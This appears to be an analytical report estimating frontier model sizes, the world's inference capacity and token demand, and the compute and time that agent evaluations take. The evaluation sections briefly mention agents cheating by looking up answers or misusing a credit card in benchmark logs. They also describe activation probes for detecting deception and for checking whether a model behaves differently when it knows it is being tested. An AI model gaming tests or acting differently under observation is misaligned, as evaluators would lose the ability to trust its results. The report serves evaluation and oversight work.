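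Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turned this into a test with 1,400 questions, many about little-known places, institutions and computer scientists. Li gave it to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did, which makes sense because facts can be stored in any expert.

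To check the method, Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the others. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three. Some were far off, such as about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron and about 18 billion for Meta's 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout. The table shows some of Li's estimates for closed models.

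| Model | Estimated total parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (with reasoning) | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

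The estimate in the last row is almost certainly too low, because Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer far more often than earlier versions and the test counts a refusal as not knowing. Li treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. The estimate for Grok-4 is more encouraging, since the 3 trillion parameters Musk implied is well within its range.

Even these wide ranges may be too narrow, because the results depend heavily on how Li scores the answers. The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the analysis and found two serious problems. Although the paper said otherwise, the code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models that guessed a lot. In addition, about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had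 wrong answers. Fixing both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which the critics did not consider reliable either.

Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper and code in about four days. Li listed estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters depending on the scoring choices, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. The revised paper, which produced the table above, drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes flawed questions. Still, only two of its calibration models have more than about a trillion parameters. At that end of the scale, a difference of one percentage point on the test changes the estimate by about 16%.

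Other methods support more modest claims. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, derives only a lower bound on a model's size from how well it continues famous texts, such as classic literature. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) uses response times and the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens. It tests this method on 32 models with at most 30 billion parameters, so nobody knows how well the method would work on a model a hundred times larger.

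### Growth, shrinkage and growth again

The largest well-known models grew quickly until 2023. By Erdil's figures, GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion, and GPT-4, released less than three years after that, had 1.8 trillion. At that pace, companies would have been releasing models with close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024.

Erdil argued at that point that leading models had become smaller instead. The best open models, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, yet outscored the original GPT-4 on a range of benchmarks. With GPT-4o at around 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion, leading models were perhaps a tenth the size of GPT-4.

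Li's test offers a weak independent check on this. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which correspond to roughly 620 and 390 billion parameters on Li's scale. Both methods suggest that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4, but Erdil estimates a ninefold reduction, while Li's scores imply a reduction of less than half. The two estimates are compatible, given the threefold error in Li's method.

Erdil expected the next generation to return to GPT-4's size or slightly exceed it, and Li's estimate of 2 trillion parameters for GPT-5 fits that. The growth of open models is easier to establish. The largest well-known ones grew about sevenfold in two years, from 405 billion parameters in July 2024 (Llama 3.1) to 671 billion that December (DeepSeek-V3), 1 trillion in July 2025 (Kimi K2) and 2.8 trillion in July 2026 (Kimi K3).

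In the spring of 2026, by contrast, the consultancy Omdia estimated that frontier models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026). The analysis predates Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The starting point probably matters too, since a few experimental models already had more than a trillion parameters in 2021.

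Active parameter counts have not risen in line with total counts. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses 104 billion per token, while GPT-3, a dense model, used all 175 billion.

The largest closed models of 2025 and early 2026 seem most likely to have 2 to 6 trillion total parameters. Li's central estimates and Musk's figures mostly fall in that range, and Kimi K3's benchmark scores show that 2.8 trillion is enough to come close to the best closed models of mid-2026. Totals of 1 trillion or 10 trillion are also consistent with the evidence. Active parameter counts are even less certain. Pope's figure of 100 billion is a guess, though it is similar to the published counts for K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. None of these estimates covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in the autumn of 2026.

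### Why developers train smaller models for longer

The Chinchilla rule minimises training compute but does not account for the compute needed to run the finished model. In 2023, Sardana and colleagues worked out how to include inference in the calculation, and Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI examined the broader trade-off between training and inference compute.

Inference quickly comes to outweigh training, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer can get equal quality by training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens or a model half that size on 6 trillion tokens.

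| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute per token in use | 200 billion FLOP | 100 billion FLOP |

The smaller model takes 50% more compute to train, but uses 100 billion fewer FLOP on every token it processes afterwards. The savings equal the extra training compute after 6 trillion tokens. Pope guesses that a leading model handles about 50 million tokens per second, and at that rate it would process 6 trillion tokens in 33 hours.

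Pope used the same guess to estimate how far companies depart from the Chinchilla rule. As a rule of thumb, the combined cost of training and inference is lowest when a company spends about the same on each. Both costs are proportional to the active parameter count, so the count cancels out, and a model should be trained on roughly as many tokens as it later processes for users. At 50 million tokens per second for two months, that comes to more than 200 trillion tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the Chinchilla rule gives 2 trillion, so Pope concludes that leading models train on about a hundred times that much text. Every input is a guess, and an error in the traffic figure changes the result in proportion. Patel had heard a rumour of 150 trillion training tokens for one model, which is close to Pope's figure but only weak support for it.

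Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, a smaller published example of the same practice, on 18 trillion tokens, or 250 per parameter. The model came close to GPT-4o's performance with about a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*.

Erdil gives other reasons why models shrank after GPT-4. Developers learned to train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Reasoning models may write ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, which makes cheap and fast tokens more valuable. Companies also began generating some of their training data with models, so a smaller model also saves money during training.

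Developers can shrink models only so far, because some abilities depend on size more than others. Li compared models of equal size released at different times. Scores on graduate-level science questions rose by about two percentage points per month, but knowledge of obscure facts did not measurably improve. The LessWrong critics re-ran the analysis of factual knowledge in several ways and got the same result each time. A developer who wants a model to remember more facts therefore needs more parameters, unless the model can look the facts up.

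Mixture-of-experts designs let a developer add those parameters without much extra arithmetic, but each added parameter improves quality only a little. Pope cites an older paper, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, in which a 64-expert model with 370 million active parameters performed as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion. Using 64 experts instead of one therefore cut the active parameters needed by only a factor of about four. Pope still considers this worthwhile for a company with enough users to fill large batches.

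Hardware may also explain when total parameter counts started rising again. Patel suggested that companies had been waiting for racks with enough memory to hold a 5-trillion-parameter model. Pope thought bandwidth was the more important limit. A company can always fit a larger model by splitting its layers across machines, but those machines work one after another, so the time to generate each token still includes the time every machine takes to read its share of the weights. In a 72-chip rack, all the chips read at once, and moving from eight linked chips to 72 made very large models fast enough to sell.

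## How much hardware does it take to serve the public?

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough chips to fill about 48,000 racks, 27,000 with GB200s and 21,000 with GB300s. In May 2026, Epoch AI combined these counts with its per-rack estimates for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open model. It estimated that the racks could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second if they did nothing else, depending on how much input comes with each request. Divided equally, that is 150,000 to 7 million tokens a month for every person on Earth.

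These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, measured by arithmetic speed. The rest included older Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Scaling up by arithmetic speed alone would put world capacity at 1.25 to 50 billion tokens per second. This estimate is probably too high, since many older chips lack circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and work in smaller groups.

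The estimate also assumes that racks run at full load day and night. Real capacity is lower for several reasons, one of which is that some of the chips sold were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had bought AI chips with the combined arithmetic speed of about 20 million H100s. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The share not yet running was probably higher for the newest racks, because many of them had only just been sold.

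Many of the working chips were training models or running experiments. Demand also peaks at certain hours, and a rack that is idle at night can't serve the next morning's requests. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut usage limits during busy hours and rewarded customers for working during quieter ones.

Finally, the best benchmark run reached only about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimated speed per rack. If 80% of the 48,000 racks were installed, half of those served users, and each reached the benchmark speed of 100,000 output tokens per second, they would produce about 2 billion tokens per second for short requests, a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. This is an original calculation with round numbers, but it shows how much Epoch AI's estimate of 20 billion depends on favourable assumptions.

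### How many tokens people use

Google said in the spring of 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products, including the summaries in its search results. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, put the total for all companies at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second.

Both totals very likely include input as well as output, so comparing them directly with a capacity in output tokens is misleading. If Google's requests have eight input tokens for each output token, only about 130 million of its 1.2 billion tokens are output. The table compares the worldwide total with the capacity of the 48,000 racks both ways. The last three columns are original calculations.

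| Input tokens per request (output always 1,000) | Output capacity per second | Input and output capacity per second | Share of capacity used, if the 5 billion includes input | Share used, if it were all output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 3% | 25% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 3% | 83% |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 8% | 1,000% |

For long requests, counting all tokens as output would suggest that the world needed ten times as many racks as it had. Counted correctly, the same traffic would take up 8% of the racks it had. Worldwide use comes to about 28% of the reduced capacity of 2 billion output tokens for short requests.

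Epoch AI also estimates that if every programmer who uses AI daily matched Meta's average use or Apple's spending limit, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The low end comes from Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is around 1 million output tokens per employee per day if each request has 25 times as much input as output. The high end comes from Apple, which reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI. At Kimi K2.6's prices, that buys about 25 million output tokens along with their input. Both ends assume that 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers use AI daily, which is the share of developers who did so in a 2025 survey.

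The racks could meet even the higher figure of 4 billion tokens per second at 25,000 input tokens per request, but not at 128,000, where Epoch AI puts their capacity at 500 million. However, demand would also be lower at 128,000, because the longer inputs would use up more of the $300. K2.6's output costs $4 per million tokens, and Epoch AI's figures imply an average of about 32 cents per million for input, most of it read from caches. At those prices, $300 would buy fewer than 7 million output tokens a day, and total demand would be about 1.1 billion per second. Epoch AI's capacity figure of 500 million assumes no caching. With every input cached, the 48,000 racks could produce about 1.3 billion tokens per second, at the 28,000 per rack estimated earlier. If both demand and capacity are calculated with caching, the racks could just about serve every programmer who uses AI daily at the limit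 Apple sets for some of its engineers.

### Is demand outgrowing supply?

The case for a coming shortage depends more on growth than on current use. Epoch AI estimates that the combined arithmetic speed of all AI chips is growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. In the long run, the slower-growing of the two limits output, so the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. Google's token count and Exponential View's worldwide token total have both been growing about tenfold a year.

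At those rates, use as a share of capacity nearly triples every year. It would reach 100% in a little over three years if it started from 3%, or in about 14 months if it started from 28%. Epoch AI concludes that a "compute crunch" is likely near, particularly for agents that work with long texts.

There is good reason to doubt this, because token counts do not show which models produced the tokens, and a small model can produce more than ten times as many on the same chips. If most of the growth comes from small models, as it may for search summaries, hardware needs are growing much more slowly than token counts. The best models, however, could need more hardware than this implies. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for output from GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for output from K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5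 nearly four times as expensive to run as K2.6.

Agents also inflate the token count, because the text they resend at every turn may count as new tokens even when the server reads it from a cache, which takes little computing. A tenfold rise in tokens that came mainly from agents could therefore require much less than a tenfold rise in computing.

Demand also depends on price. Developers cut prices sharply while usage was growing, so part of the growth was a response to cheaper tokens. If chips ran short, prices would rise and people would drop the least valuable uses or switch to smaller models, which keep getting better. Epoch AI also expects large models to become more expensive while most people use small ones, so its "crunch" is mainly a forecast about the price of the best models.

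The leading companies can also take computing power from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers had less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other companies' models or selected posts and advertisements for social media users. OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid some of those users of chips, at least for a few years.

### What happened in the second half of 2026

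The clearest series is for Google's API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens per minute for the third quarter of 2025. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported more than 16 billion, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported nearly 32 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Usage therefore grew about 4.6-fold in a year, much closer to the growth in supply than to tenfold.

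This series leaves out Google's search engine and its Gemini app, whose traffic may have grown at a different rate. It also counts only the tokens Google supplied, which may be fewer than customers wanted. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2026 that the company was still short of computing capacity.

Other evidence suggests that chips were scarce. Hourly rental prices had already risen about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that Google, which probably owns more AI chips than any other company, agreed to rent 110,000 more from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October. That works out to about $11.50 per chip-hour. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis had put the price of a GB300 on a long contract at $3.96 an hour. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI only presumes that SpaceX's chips are of the same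 generation, and the price may cover other services. Still, a threefold difference is hard to explain without a shortage.

Anthropic faces the same pressure. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra. The ratio of revenue to this spending fell from 2.08 to 1.72, which Anthropic attributed mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

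Yet the price of tokens did not rise as one would expect in a severe shortage. Anthropic estimated that its own price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Rijo reports that Google limited free Gemini accounts to its smallest model, Flash-Lite, from 9 October. This resembles Epoch AI's forecast that ordinary users would move to smaller models, but Google gave no reason and may simply have wanted more people to pay. So far, the scarcity has raised AI companies' costs more than the prices they charge.

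A surplus is also possible. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic calls the market for computing "intensely competitive" and discloses commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for future capacity (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). An amended version a week later raised the total to about $895 billion, according to Sacra. Anthropic must pay even if its customers leave (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

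### How much of a company's computing serves users

The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five leading developers had for all purposes at the end of 2025. The last column is this report's own conversion into GB200 racks, each equal to about 182 H100s.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Equivalent in GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9,600 |
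| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8,700 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6,500 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5,500 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3,500 |

The OpenAI estimate is one of the firmer ones. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power each type of chip needs and the mix of types Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion bill for rented computing, gives almost the same result, 1.64 million H100 equivalents. The DeepMind and Meta estimates are much weaker because Epoch AI had to guess how those companies divide their chips between AI models and other products.

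The share of computing spent on inference is also best known for OpenAI. About half of its 2025 computing budget, or roughly $8 billion, went to research and development, including training, which leaves about half for serving users. The budget excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI thinks these could add as much as 25% to OpenAI's total, which would raise the share for inference to around 60%.

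Half of OpenAI's fleet is equivalent to about 4,800 GB200 racks. If those racks ran a model like Kimi K2.6 on short requests, they could produce about 480 million output tokens per second at the speed SemiAnalysis measured, or 1.9 billion at the speed Epoch AI estimated. OpenAI's actual output may be quite different, since nobody outside the company knows the sizes of the models it runs or how many requests each handles.

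Anthropic spent more than half of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. Its budget, unlike OpenAI's, includes most of the computing that cloud companies use to sell its models, so the two companies' shares are not directly comparable. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025, but Sacra's figures do not separate out spending on serving customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 total.

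### Electricity per request

The throughput figures also give a rough estimate of the electricity each request uses. Epoch AI puts the power for a GB200 chip at about 2,090 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a full rack draws about 150 kilowatts at peak. Dividing that power by the number of requests the rack completes per second gives the energy per request. The values in the table were calculated for this report, not measured, and are for Kimi K2.6 with 1,000 output tokens per request.

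| Input per request | Output tokens per second per rack | Electricity per request |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI's estimated speed | 420,000 | 0.1 Wh |
| 8,000 tokens, best benchmark speed | 100,000 | 0.4 Wh |
| 25,000 tokens | 125,000 | 0.3 Wh |
| 128,000 tokens, processed from scratch | 10,000 | 4.2 Wh |
| 128,000 tokens, all from a cache | 28,000 | 1.5 Wh |

A watt-hour (Wh) runs a 10-watt light bulb for six minutes. The figures leave out cooling and electrical losses in the building, which add 10% to 70% in the range Epoch AI uses for data centres. They also leave out training and chips that are switched on but idle. A model that needed ten times as many racks to serve the same requests would use ten times as much electricity per request.

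An estimate based on a company's total power includes much more. If half of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts served users around the clock, it would use about 23 million kilowatt-hours a day. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra, so this comes to about 23 Wh per user per day. That figure covers idle chips and OpenAI's work for business customers, as well as people's own conversations. The estimate is rough, because data centres rarely draw their full power and OpenAI's capacity has grown since the end of 2025.

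## How much computing does it take to evaluate a leading model?

A public service has to keep up with whatever its users send, but an evaluation is a fixed amount of work. An evaluator can estimate it with one multiplication:

tokens = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × settings tested

A setting is one version of the model with one set of tools and instructions. For example, an evaluator might test the same model with and without web access, or before and after the developer adds safeguards. Dividing the total by a machine's throughput gives the time the evaluation takes.

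Question-and-answer tests take little computing. Li's test of factual knowledge has 1,400 questions. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, one pass takes 14 million output tokens. A GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 would generate that many in 35 seconds, at Epoch AI's estimated speed of 400,000 tokens per second.

Agent tests take far more. The model works towards a goal by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next, sometimes for hours. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, write that agents often use hundreds of thousands of tokens in one attempt. Most of this is old text, because the software sends the model the whole history again at every step. If each step adds a tokens, then after n steps the model has received:

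input tokens = a × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model processes the whole context again every time, 100 steps use about 5 million input tokens and 200 steps use about 20 million. Most of these tokens can come from a KV cache.

Agents also need somewhere to run their commands, so each attempt usually gets its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that the agent can break without damaging anything else. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of these at once, which cut their evaluation time from weeks to hours. Most of the virtual machines run on ordinary processors, but some tasks also need AI chips.

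### Why evaluators repeat and vary their tests

Models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. How much it helps to repeat a test depends on the tasks. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

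Suppose a test has 500 tasks with that mix, and that the model passes the mixed ones half the time. The standard error, a measure of how far the score is likely to be from the model's true average on tasks of this kind, is then:

standard error = √((0.167 + 0.083 ÷ attempts) ÷ tasks)

The 0.167 comes from differences between tasks and the 0.083 from chance within a task. With one attempt per task the error is 2.2 percentage points, and with ten attempts it is 1.9. Using the same number of tokens as the ten-attempt run to try ten times as many tasks once each would reduce the error to 0.7. For a general estimate of ability, extra tasks therefore reduce the error much more than extra attempts, if the evaluator can get more tasks.

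Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same tasks, since the choice of tasks then affects both. They are also the only way to find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of attempts, ten attempts have about a 90% chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Evaluators also have to decide how much computing a model may use on each attempt. In a July 2026 note on measuring ability, METR treats a score as a curve that depends on the amount of computing used, because many models keep improving with more tokens or tries. AlphaCode, an early code-writing system, solved almost no problems on its first try, more than 15% with 1,000 tries, and more than 30% with a million. More tries can keep helping for a long time if a program can recognise a correct answer. Without such a program, taking a majority vote among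 the answers stops helping after several hundred.

There is no obvious limit to set on the number of tokens a model can use in an evaluation. Evaluators often raise the limit until scores level off, as METR did for its first measurements of long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute instead used a cap of 2.5 million tokens in one recent analysis, because models without the cap succeeded too often for the institute to calculate a result. A cap like this is fine for ranking models but less suitable for ruling out a danger, since a determined attacker could use more tokens.

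Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, takes further runs. An agent works through a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and passes messages back and forth, and a badly fitting scaffold can make a capable model look weak. METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses among several scaffolds and fixes spurious failures before starting the main test. Evaluators can't replace this work by turning every setting to its maximum. Kapoor and colleagues found that asking models to reason harder lowered their accuracy in more than half of the runs.

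The total also rises in proportion to the number of model versions tested. If a developer tests four checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) in three settings each, it needs twelve times the computing of a single test.

Finally, evaluators have to check the results. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to read the logs of four of their benchmarks. It found some agents looking up the answers online and others using the wrong credit card to book flights. METR likewise uses models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, then has several people review the flagged runs. Reading the logs takes little computing. A rack that processes 1.3 to 3.8 million tokens per second, the range calculated earlier for long and short requests, could read 5 billion tokens of logs in about 20 minutes to an hour. A grader that writes long explanations or reads each log several times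 needs correspondingly more computing.

### What evaluations have cost

Kapoor and colleagues' project is a useful early reference point because it reports both cost and tokens. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs, an average of $1.84 and 115,000 tokens per attempt.

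The averages work out to $16 per million tokens. That is suspiciously high, since Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive of the nine models, cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. The logs probably leave out much of the repeated text that the companies charged for. Even if the true count was ten times higher, one GB200 rack running a trillion-parameter model could process all of it in about two hours. Such evaluations take weeks when run one task at a time, mostly because of time spent waiting for single answers, for tools, and for people to fix what breaks.

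Later figures cover narrower tests of more expensive models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of Kapoor and colleagues' benchmarks at roughly $800. One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software problems that include images, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three leading models, according to figures that *EarlyEval* (2026) takes from a public leaderboard of coding agents. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, calculates its Intelligence Index from a collection of tests, and The Decoder reports the cost of a full run for two of Anthropic's models.

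| Evaluation | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 2025 | 9 models, 9 benchmarks, 21,730 attempts | about $40,000 |
| Eight of the same benchmarks | 1 agent | about $800 (median) |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 1 pass, most expensive of 3 models | over $2,200 |
| Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 4.8 | full run | $4,970 |
| Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5 | full run | $9,940 |

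These prices include the developer's profit, but they can be used to calculate the maximum number of tokens. Fable 5's output cost $50 per million tokens, so its index run can't have produced more than about 200 million. A rack would generate that many in eight minutes at Epoch AI's rate for K2.6. Fable 5 is probably larger than K2.6 and would take longer, but hardly more than a few hours. Opus 4.8 cost exactly half as much per token and half as much for the full run, so the two models must have used about the same number of tokens.

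Newer models don't always use the same number of tokens as older ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of reading cached input by 75%, probably because Fable 5.1 used more tokens. A budget based on last year's model may therefore be too small, even if the tasks and prices stay the same.

Stopping runs early can reduce the computing an evaluation takes. *EarlyEval* predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction's confidence is high enough. On three benchmarks, this used substantially fewer tokens and left the ranking of agents largely unchanged. The method makes sense for a leaderboard, but I don't expect safety evaluators to rely on it, because the predictor learns from other agents and is least trustworthy when a model can do something no earlier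 model could.

### How longer tasks raise the cost

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

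Each measurement takes six runs per task, or about 1,000 runs in all. With the UK institute's cap of 2.5 million tokens per run, the total would be at most about 2.5 billion tokens. METR thinks the runs should in theory take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure fails, some tasks need repair, and people have to review the results.

The tests have to get harder as models improve. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Within weeks, 31 was too few for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. More attempts at the existing tasks would have done little to narrow that range, because so few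 of them were long.

By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The exact horizons are somewhat uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move any model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

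A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. If the tokens per attempt grow in proportion to the length of the task, testing a model at the limit of its ability takes ten times as many tokens each year, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows only 3.4-fold. Token use may grow more slowly than this, because better models often need fewer steps. Even at tenfold growth, evaluations would remain a tiny share of all computing for years, because they start from a small base.

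Expert time may become a tighter limit on evaluation than computing. Having two experts complete each of 50 tasks at 27 hours apiece would take 2,700 hours of skilled work. Some of METR's newer tasks also have no automatic check, so people have to grade them, and adding chips doesn't speed that up. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful.

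### An illustrative evaluation

Suppose an evaluator runs a model on 500 agent tasks, ten times each, and lets it write a million tokens per attempt. That comes to 5 billion output tokens for one setting. The table shows how long one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 would take to generate them at the throughput rates from earlier sections.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Time for 5 billion output tokens |
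|---|---|---|
| 8,000, Epoch AI's estimate | 400,000 | 3.5 hours |
| 8,000, best benchmark run | 100,000 | 14 hours |
| 25,000 | 125,000 | 11 hours |
| 128,000, all from a cache | 28,000 | 2 days |
| 128,000, processed from scratch | 10,000 | 5.8 days |

If the agent writes 1,000 tokens per step, the evaluation requires 5 million requests, with 40 billion input tokens in the first row and 640 billion in the last. Long agent tasks are more like the last two rows than the first, and with good caching most of them should take closer to two days than six.

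Eight GB200 chips are enough to run this evaluation, because they can hold K2.6. They would take at least nine times as long as the full rack, which is 31 hours in the best case and 52 days in the worst. A model with 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits would need most of a rack's chips to run well, and a whole rack would take 20 to 35 hours to evaluate it at the shortest input length.

Extra racks help only up to a point, because the model has to generate the tokens in each attempt one after another. On one rack in the 3.5-hour case, all 5,000 attempts could run at once at 80 tokens per second each. Adding racks could raise that speed, but only to about 200 tokens per second without speculative decoding. At that speed, a million-token attempt takes at least 1.4 hours, so ten racks could not finish in 21 minutes, a tenth of the one-rack time.

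The agents' own computers can be a stricter limit. Running 5,000 attempts at once takes 5,000 virtual machines. With 500, the evaluator would have to work in ten batches, which would take at least 14 hours even if every command finished instantly. In practice, an agent may wait minutes for a software test to finish. In Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, one of METR's tests of AI research ability, the agent has to train a small language model quickly. Such a task needs AI chips for the agent's experiments in addition to the chips that run the agent.

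Testing four checkpoints in three settings would multiply every time in the table by twelve. The first row would then take 42 hours, and the last would take about ten weeks, or one week on ten racks. At Fable 5's list price, the output tokens for a single setting would cost a customer $250,000, about 25 times the cost of Fable 5's full Intelligence Index run.

Actual tests before a model's release are often much smaller than this. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API and used five tasks. It also had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible, but based its September 2026 assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Ten business days is barely enough for one of METR's time-horizon measurements, so time probably limited these tests more than the supply of chips did.

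### Tests that need access to the machine

An evaluator who uses an API needs no AI chips to run the model, but has to trust the company about what is running. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without changing its name or telling anyone. They also warn that marketplaces such as OpenRouter could serve the same model at different precisions under one name. Even an openly described service can mix models. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system sent requests flagged by its safety filter to older models, which wrote about 4% of the output. This hardly affects an average score, but it could matter a great deal in a test of dangerous abilities, where the flagged requests are the ones of interest.

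Some tests, such as those that examine a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for each token), cannot be run through an ordinary API. Evaluators can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise activation patterns that accompany deception, for example. They can also change the activations during a run to see whether the model behaves differently when it no longer represents the situation as a test. Both methods require the evaluator, or someone the evaluator trusts, to control the software on the chips.

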